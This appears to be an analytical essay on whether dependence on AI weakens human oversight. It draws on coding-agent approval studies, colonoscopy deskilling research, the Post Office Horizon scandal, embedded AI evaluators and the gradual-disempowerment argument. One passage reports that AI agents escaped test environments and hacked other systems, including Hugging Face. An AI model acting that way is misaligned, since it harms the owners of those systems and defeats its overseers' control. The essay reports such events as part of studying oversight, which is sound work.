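Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and can run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's own agent, Claude Code. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they chose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40 per cent.

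Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but interruptions might rise even if users were no more alert. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. So the total number of corrections could have stayed the same or fallen. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who distrusted the agent had less reason to keep using it.

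People seem to interrupt agents more to correct their work than to prevent accidents. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar pattern. Some 65 per cent said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting may therefore do little to prevent accidents, particularly as a command that deletes files can finish before anyone reacts.

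Some of the change does look like a sensible shift of effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that developers begin supervising agents while configuring them and planning the work. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Reading one plan can prevent an hour of misdirected work, while most individual requests are harmless.

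### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Nearly all the requests may deserve approval, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

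Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time when it came after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with complacency, but testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The testers were using a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it replaced most of these requests with an automated check. But even the early figure of 17 per cent is very low. These testers had little reason to defend the agent, since they were using it for a paid study and could stop afterwards, so people can evidently approve a dangerous action without depending on the system.

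### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of the 203 developers said they often approved, without close review, at least one of seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

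These developers may have been more lenient about actions than code because code is easier to check. They can reread code on the screen, but to judge a permission request they have to predict, in the middle of another task, what a command will do. Trust in their agents alone might have made them lenient about both. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were also less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without looking closely.

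The developers don't seem to have weighed the risks carefully when deciding what to review. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than the others did. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards to compensate. Some of this leniency is reasonable, since many actions are familiar and low-risk. Some developers may also have been working in isolated test environments where a mistake would do little damage.

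These are also people's own accounts of what they do, and reviewers' accounts can be unreliable, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes in describing an eye-tracking study. Developers in the study looked longer at code labelled as AI-written and changed their approach, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall, and what they did differed from what they intended.

### Looking without finding

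Dissanayake and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment that showed what people checked and whether the checking worked. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, was wrong and failed an automatic test in two, and contained a "silent" defect, a mistake that the test didn't detect, in the other two. In a billing task, for example, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

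Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so it was little help in telling whether they had missed one.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its own work. But many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. Rerunning the example from the instructions, for instance, can't reveal a mistake with refunds if the example doesn't contain one. A participant could find the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. The experiment therefore provides more evidence that participants checked poorly than that they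 checked little.

The published counts also show where each failed check went wrong:

| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory test alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

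In the first 34 of these cases, participants did nothing that exposed the defect, so they had nothing to excuse. Only the five people who saw evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it could have been explaining it away, and they may just have misread the output. But the setting was poorly suited to detecting whether people defend an AI they depend on, because nobody needed the agent after the session.

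Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If regular use made people lenient, regular users should have missed more defects, but with 36 participants a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

Attention recovered after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9 per cent). This pattern fits complacency, since a single success is enough to make people relax. But the 11 tasks came from only six people. The totals elsewhere in the paper also imply one more fixed defect than these two groups contain, and if it belonged to the smaller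 group, that group's success rate would double.

Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of knowledge workers suggests that something similar may happen outside programming. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, people who were more confident in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. But they may have been confident because the AI was good at their particular tasks, in which case less effort could be sensible. To show that they checked too little, researchers would also need to know how many errors the workers missed.

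### Do doctors lose skill?

The most widely discussed evidence of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others.

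The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and after they began using AI they still did nearly half of their examinations without it. A skill that people have practised for decades and still use most weeks seems unlikely to fade in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it, which is closer to a change in attention than to a loss of skill. They also cite an experiment on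 breast screening in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

The patients and the workload had changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Even when doctors used AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but AI usually raises the detection rate, so something besides the doctors' ability may have changed.

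A longer study in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The measure of skill was the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

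| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods for either group. But they can't rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

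The two studies may not conflict. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. They also lost access to it completely, whereas the Polish doctors had it on some days and not others, and may have carried relaxed habits from days with the AI into days without it. The Norwegian measure also excluded small polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss.

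There is little other evidence. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about research by Okumura and colleagues, describes a "reassuring signal" that doctors learn from AI in the long run. It is still reasonable to worry that people will lose skills they don't use, especially if they start their careers with AI and never learn to work without it. The colonoscopy studies don't settle the question, because they followed qualified doctors who kept practising.

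### Does anyone excuse the system's faults?

Evidence of motivated defence would have to show that operators' need for the tool leads them to excuse errors they know about, discount warnings or fail to report faults. One result in the survey by Wu and colleagues comes close. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge.

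A defender of system justification theory could see this as developers discounting warnings. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, so heavier use doesn't fully explain it. But the survey didn't establish which came first, and the causation could run the other way, because people who let an agent act unchecked will probably see more go wrong. Developers who know more about incidents may also supervise in other ways, such as watching the agent work.

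Other answers in the survey make it less likely that many developers excuse their agents' faults. Most said they were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68 per cent) or running unsafe commands (62 per cent). For 11 of the 12 common problems the survey asked about, developers who had the problem more often were less likely to think their agents worth the money, a link that would be absent if they excused the faults completely. The correlation for plausible but incorrect output was −0.26.

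Even with a correlation of that size, some people may be forgiving of an agent's problems. Wu and colleagues could look for them by asking developers how hard it would be to work without an agent. If system justification theory is right, the link between problems and a poor opinion of the agent should be weaker among those who would find it hardest. The survey didn't ask this, and measures of use can't replace the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, but some could presumably switch to a rival agent without much difficulty.

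People sometimes overrate AI tools. Wu and colleagues cite research by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers believed the AI tools of early 2025 had sped up their work, although they took 19 per cent longer with them. The developers may have misjudged this because they wanted to believe in the tools, or because waiting for an AI to write code feels quicker than writing it. We can't tell from the error whether they needed the tools.

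The survey suggests that dependence can reduce scrutiny without improving anyone's opinion of AI. Half the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46 per cent worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. One complained that the AI created more work than it saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it". This is closer to resignation than to rationalization, and it may be the most direct way that dependence reduces scrutiny. A developer who has no time to write the code herself has little to gain from finding problems that would make her reject it.

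None of these studies varied how much people needed a tool and then recorded how they judged a fault they had already seen, so they can't isolate motivated defence. But they show that people can scrutinise a tool much less even without a motive to defend it.

### A test that separates inattention from defence

Before an organisation can correct a fault, an operator usually has to notice it and then report it. The share of faults that operators report is therefore

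P(report) = P(notice) × P(report, if noticed).

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors a month at each of two insurance offices. Staff at the first office notice 25 errors and report 24, while staff at the second notice 80 and also report 24. The first office misses most of the errors, and the second notices most of them but leaves 56 of those unreported. A manager who counts only the reports will miss this difference and think the offices are equally good at checking.

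Researchers could separate complacency from lost skill by changing how much attention and skill an operator needs. For example, they could give operators plenty of time and a reward for each error they find. Complacent operators should do much better because they still know how to find errors, while those who have lost the skill should improve little.

The researchers could then show everyone the same errors beside the correct answers and ask them in private how serious each error is, which takes little attention or skill. Adding this step to the proposed experiment on insurance complaints, where switching tools is hard for some people and easy for others, would test whether people defend a tool they depend on. People who can't easily switch are probably defending their tool if they judge an error more leniently only when told that their own tool made it.

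Asking in private matters because an employee may stay silent for other reasons. If she privately calls an error serious but never reports it, she may fear for her job, or her organisation may suppress fault reports.

Inattention can also be motivated. Shepherd and Kay's participants avoided bad news before they had read it, and an operator might similarly avoid the checks most likely to reveal a problem. This test would not distinguish her from a complacent operator. Researchers could detect such avoidance by comparing people with the same workload and experience of the tool's errors. If those who would find it harder to switch tools check less, ordinary complacency can't explain the difference.

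### Different causes need different remedies

To counter complacency, an organisation could bring staff's attention back at the right moments, for example by planting harmless errors among the AI's outputs and telling staff afterwards which ones they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly showed participants their results halfway through. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second, although practice may also have helped. Fewer and more informative permission requests should also help, since people seem to stop reading them after the first few dozen.

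None of this would help much if an operator has already seen an error and decided that it doesn't matter. If she is reminded of another error, she can excuse that one too, and she may dismiss planted errors as artificial. If she excuses the tool because she can't do without it, her employer could make it easier to switch, for instance by keeping a second tool ready. The employer could also have someone whose own work doesn't depend on the tool judge its errors.

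However, using independent reviewers does not prevent complacency. Anthropic's testers had little reason to protect the agent and still approved most of the dangerous commands. If a company thinks its staff are defending the AI when they are actually complacent, it could hire outside reviewers who soon become just as inattentive. It could also mistake defence for complacency and put its effort into improving warnings about problems its staff already recognise.

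To keep their skills, people need to work regularly without AI, which takes time and may mean worse results on those days. A clinic would have to decide how many unassisted examinations its doctors need, and it could hardly justify many if doctors were more likely to miss adenomas during them. The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors may not need special practice, at least over a year or so.

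Organisations can also reduce how much depends on the operator. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more freedom, 34 per cent of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, and 19 per cent mentioned being able to undo or contain its mistakes. An agent without access to customer data can't leak it, and a team can restore a deleted file from a backup even if the person who approved the deletion was distracted, out of practice or too attached to the agent to object.

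## Do organisations and governments that cannot do without a system stop questioning it?

If an organisation is lenient with a system it needs, its managers may have come to believe the system is sound, which would be system justification. Or they may know about its faults and hide them, or complain openly but keep it because replacing it would cost too much.

### When other jobs seem scarce

In *Motivated employee blindness*, Proudfoot, Kay and Mann (2015) predicted that employees would be least alert to waste when the economy is weak, even though their employer can least afford it then. In four experiments, they led employees to believe that the job market was either weak or fairly healthy, then asked them about problems at their own organisations.

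Employees who thought jobs were scarce rated their organisation as less inefficient in the first experiment and named fewer problems in the second. They played down the effects of its inefficiencies in the third, and listed more good points about how it was run for every bad one in the fourth.

Like the emigration experiments, the method changed how easy it seemed to leave but nothing about the organisation itself. The results are more directly relevant to operator scrutiny than most of the earlier research, because an employee who can't think of any problems has none to report.

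Fear might explain some of this. An employee worried about her job may not want to criticise her employer in writing, even to a researcher. She could also infer that a company still paying her in a bad year is fairly well run, although in that case she should think better of other surviving companies too. Kay co-wrote this paper as well, so it isn't independent support for his earlier findings.

Inefficiency is also a mild fault, and someone who overlooks a slow purchasing department may still report a falsified safety record. The people who decide whether to keep an AI system, such as finance directors, often have the best job prospects elsewhere, so they may feel less stuck than the staff who use it.

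### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999, the British Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed shortfalls, the subpostmasters who ran the branches usually had to repay the money, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

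The Post Office needed Horizon to run its branches. It also needed the software to be reliable, because faults would cast doubt on the debts it had collected and the convictions it had won. Each successful prosecution therefore made it harder to admit a fault.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the Horizon system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. The inquiry published this finding in July 2025 in the first volume of his report, which covers the victims' suffering and compensation. He was still working on the rest a year later, according to the inquiry's *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026). For now, the best evidence on why managers defended Horizon comes from court and inquiry documents and testimony.

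Some staff knew of faults early on. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu employees discussed a fault that could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they didn't. According to the meeting notes, news of it could damage subpostmasters' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in progress. That same year Rod Ismay, a senior manager, defended the software in an internal report. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and would have to stop prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system.

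In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, told the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had not told the courts about faults he knew of. People appealing against their convictions did not see this advice until 2020.

Fear of liability explains most of this conduct, even if managers had no motive to believe in Horizon. A manager who privately thought the software was unreliable had as much reason to avoid a review as one who trusted it. Ismay's warning would have applied even to a review that found no faults in Horizon, because commissioning any review would have looked like an admission of doubt.

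Fear of liability is a less convincing explanation for managers who never heard about the faults. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry that she had been too trusting. She may have wanted to believe in a system that her organisation couldn't do without, or Fujitsu and her own staff may have misinformed her. It was also in her interest to say this after a scandal. In a Post Office statement (2025), the current chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters", but people can ignore complaints for any of these reasons.

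Subpostmasters depended on Horizon at least as much as managers did. They couldn't run a branch on any other software, and many had put their savings into the business. Yet 555 of them sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon had not been reliable. Many others didn't sue and paid the shortfalls that Horizon showed, some because they assumed the mistake was their own. Still, the people who did most to expose the faults depended on the system. They had reason to speak up because a fault could take their savings, while managers had more to fear from admitting that the fault existed.

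The courts made Horizon's faults harder to expose. They presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, so subpostmasters had to find errors in software they couldn't inspect. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was reliable before using its records as evidence, but Parliament voted to repeal that rule in 1999, and the check was gone before the Post Office came to depend on Horizon.

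### Official action against AI companies

Widespread use of AI has not stopped public authorities from acting against its developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In early December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

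The two largest American school districts have gone further and restricted AI itself. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

These cases count against the idea that governments will stop questioning AI once their citizens use it every day. They are weaker evidence about dependence, because none of these authorities clearly needed the system it acted against. A school district can ban chatbots fairly easily if its lessons still work without them. A better test would be a district that had replaced half its tutors with an AI system and then found that it taught fractions badly.

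Good examples on the other side are hard to find. No public body or company seems to have admitted keeping a faulty AI system because replacing it would cost too much. Such cases may well exist without being public, since regulators seldom announce investigations they have decided not to open, and a company gains nothing by telling its supplier that it can't leave. They may also take years to emerge. Many organisations have used their current AI systems for only a year or two, while Horizon had been running for two decades before the High Court ruled against the Post Office.

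The American military clearly relied on Anthropic when the government and the company came into dispute in 2026. It was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and gave the Defense Department and other agencies in a similar position six months to phase them out.

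Dependence seems to have slowed the government down without making it more lenient. The phase-out period suggests that officials could not switch Claude off overnight, but they were willing to break with its provider. OpenAI soon agreed to supply the military's classified networks, and Emerson's definition implies that an alternative supplier makes a customer less dependent. However, the government wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions and was not objecting to faults in the model. The dispute therefore shows that a dependent government can confront a provider, but not that it will look for flaws in the provider's product.

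### Evaluators who need access

AI companies let outside organisations test their models and safety practices, but these evaluators need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the nonprofit evaluator takes no payment for this work but has received access and free use of models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed there, METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download and test.

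In Emerson's terms, this dependence gives the companies power over METR. METR is unusually frank about the effects in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR let any of them leave the project without the public finding out. Because its work relies on good relationships with companies, METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting their requests to remove passages. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

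METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that its staff came to think better of the companies. They knew what they were giving up in return for access and told their readers. This was a bargain rather than a rationalization, although it reduced what the public learned.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer arrangements with evaluators, who work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models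 deceive their developers, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the rules on publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
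| What the evaluator can disclose about removals | Whether the company removed anything, and whether important findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | No published rule | Apollo can use them only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers, which is plausible because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. But outsiders can't check whether the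 evidence supports the conclusions, and have to rely on METR's judgement.

Access to Anthropic hasn't stopped METR from disagreeing with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which a company could easily have found embarrassing. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports.

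Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic effectively and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

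Revocable authority is the more serious problem, because more staff or stricter rules on friendships wouldn't solve it. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors for writing an unwelcome report. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, an evaluator that needs the company's permission to do its work is only partly independent.

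OpenAI's arrangements have drawn similar criticism. Sam Altman pledged to give evaluators the same level of access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the pledge, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. Some of the access is also brief. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour in its models.

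Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work could make models safer while the public learns very little from it. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm with offers like that can more easily risk displeasing a client than one that relies on the client for its next project.

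It is hard to say whether embedded evaluators will become more sympathetic to their hosts over time, because the arrangements are only weeks old. People who share an office for months may also come to trust each other for good reasons as well as bad ones. Researchers could check by giving the same evidence to embedded evaluators and to equally qualified people who had never worked with the company. If the embedded evaluators judged the risks less serious, but only for their own host, that would suggest motivated belief. A legal right of access would remove the companies' main leverage over evaluators, but not this kind of sympathy.

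### Keeping a system that nobody defends

An organisation can remain dependent on a system after changing its mind about it, as the Post Office did with Horizon. By 2025 the Post Office had apologised for its treatment of subpostmasters and was paying compensation, but it was still running its branches on Horizon because its project to build a replacement had fallen years behind. This is an example of commercial lock-in, where the cost of switching keeps a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

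A locked-in customer can see a system's faults clearly and still be right, from its own point of view, to keep it. It loses money by switching if

F × T < S,

where F is what the faults cost it each year compared with the best alternative, T is the number of years it expects to use the replacement, and S is the cost of switching. Suppose faults in a hospital's AI system for booking operations cost the hospital £300,000 a year, and replacing the system would cost £2 million. Over five years the faults would cost £1.5 million, so the hospital keeps the system, even if every manager thinks it is bad. The provider could let the faults grow to nearly £400,000 a year before the hospital had a financial reason to leave.

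If delayed operations also cost patients £500,000 a year, the total harm over five years is £4 million, twice the cost of a new system. But the hospital doesn't pay the patients' share, so it still has no financial reason to switch, and oversight fails even though nobody has misjudged the system.

System justification would make matters worse by lowering the managers' estimate of what the faults cost (F). If they convinced themselves that the faults cost only £100,000 a year, they might stop pressing the provider for repairs and not look for alternatives. An auditor could detect this by asking them in confidence what the faults cost and checking their answers against the booking records. Managers who give the right figure are locked in. Those who give a figure that is far too low may be defending the system or may just have poor records, so the auditor would also need to ask managers at hospitals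 that could switch easily, for comparison.

The remedies differ too. Better information about faults could help managers who underestimate them, but it won't help a hospital that already knows the figures and keeps the system because switching is too expensive. A contract could make switching cheaper by requiring the provider to hand over the hospital's data in a form that other systems can read. A law that made the hospital pay for harm to patients would also make it more expensive to keep a faulty system.

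### When institutions need people less

Lock-in usually means that one customer is stuck with one supplier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, considers whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, individually reasonable decisions to replace human work with AI. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone coming to believe that the new arrangements were fair.

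The argument is that these institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they have needed human work and cooperation. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it can't ignore them entirely. If AI did most of that work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens. By Emerson's formula, people's power over the state would shrink as the state came to need them less.

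Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to a rival that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, even if managers at both companies would prefer human control. Kulveit and colleagues also expect changes in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying against rules that would slow its adoption.

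Oversight could weaken even while surveys show strong and growing public support for regulation, because officials might no longer be able to inspect AI systems without using AI, or suspend a system without also suspending pensions. A study that measured only attitudes would not detect this.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future and do not report evidence that it has begun. Their argument depends on how quickly AI replaces people and on whether governments respond while they still can. Citizens would keep their votes, and a government that taxed AI companies heavily could use the money to make people better off. But some governments funded by oil revenue have paid their citizens well without giving them much say in how they are governed, so prosperity alone would not guarantee that people could still correct the systems they relied on.
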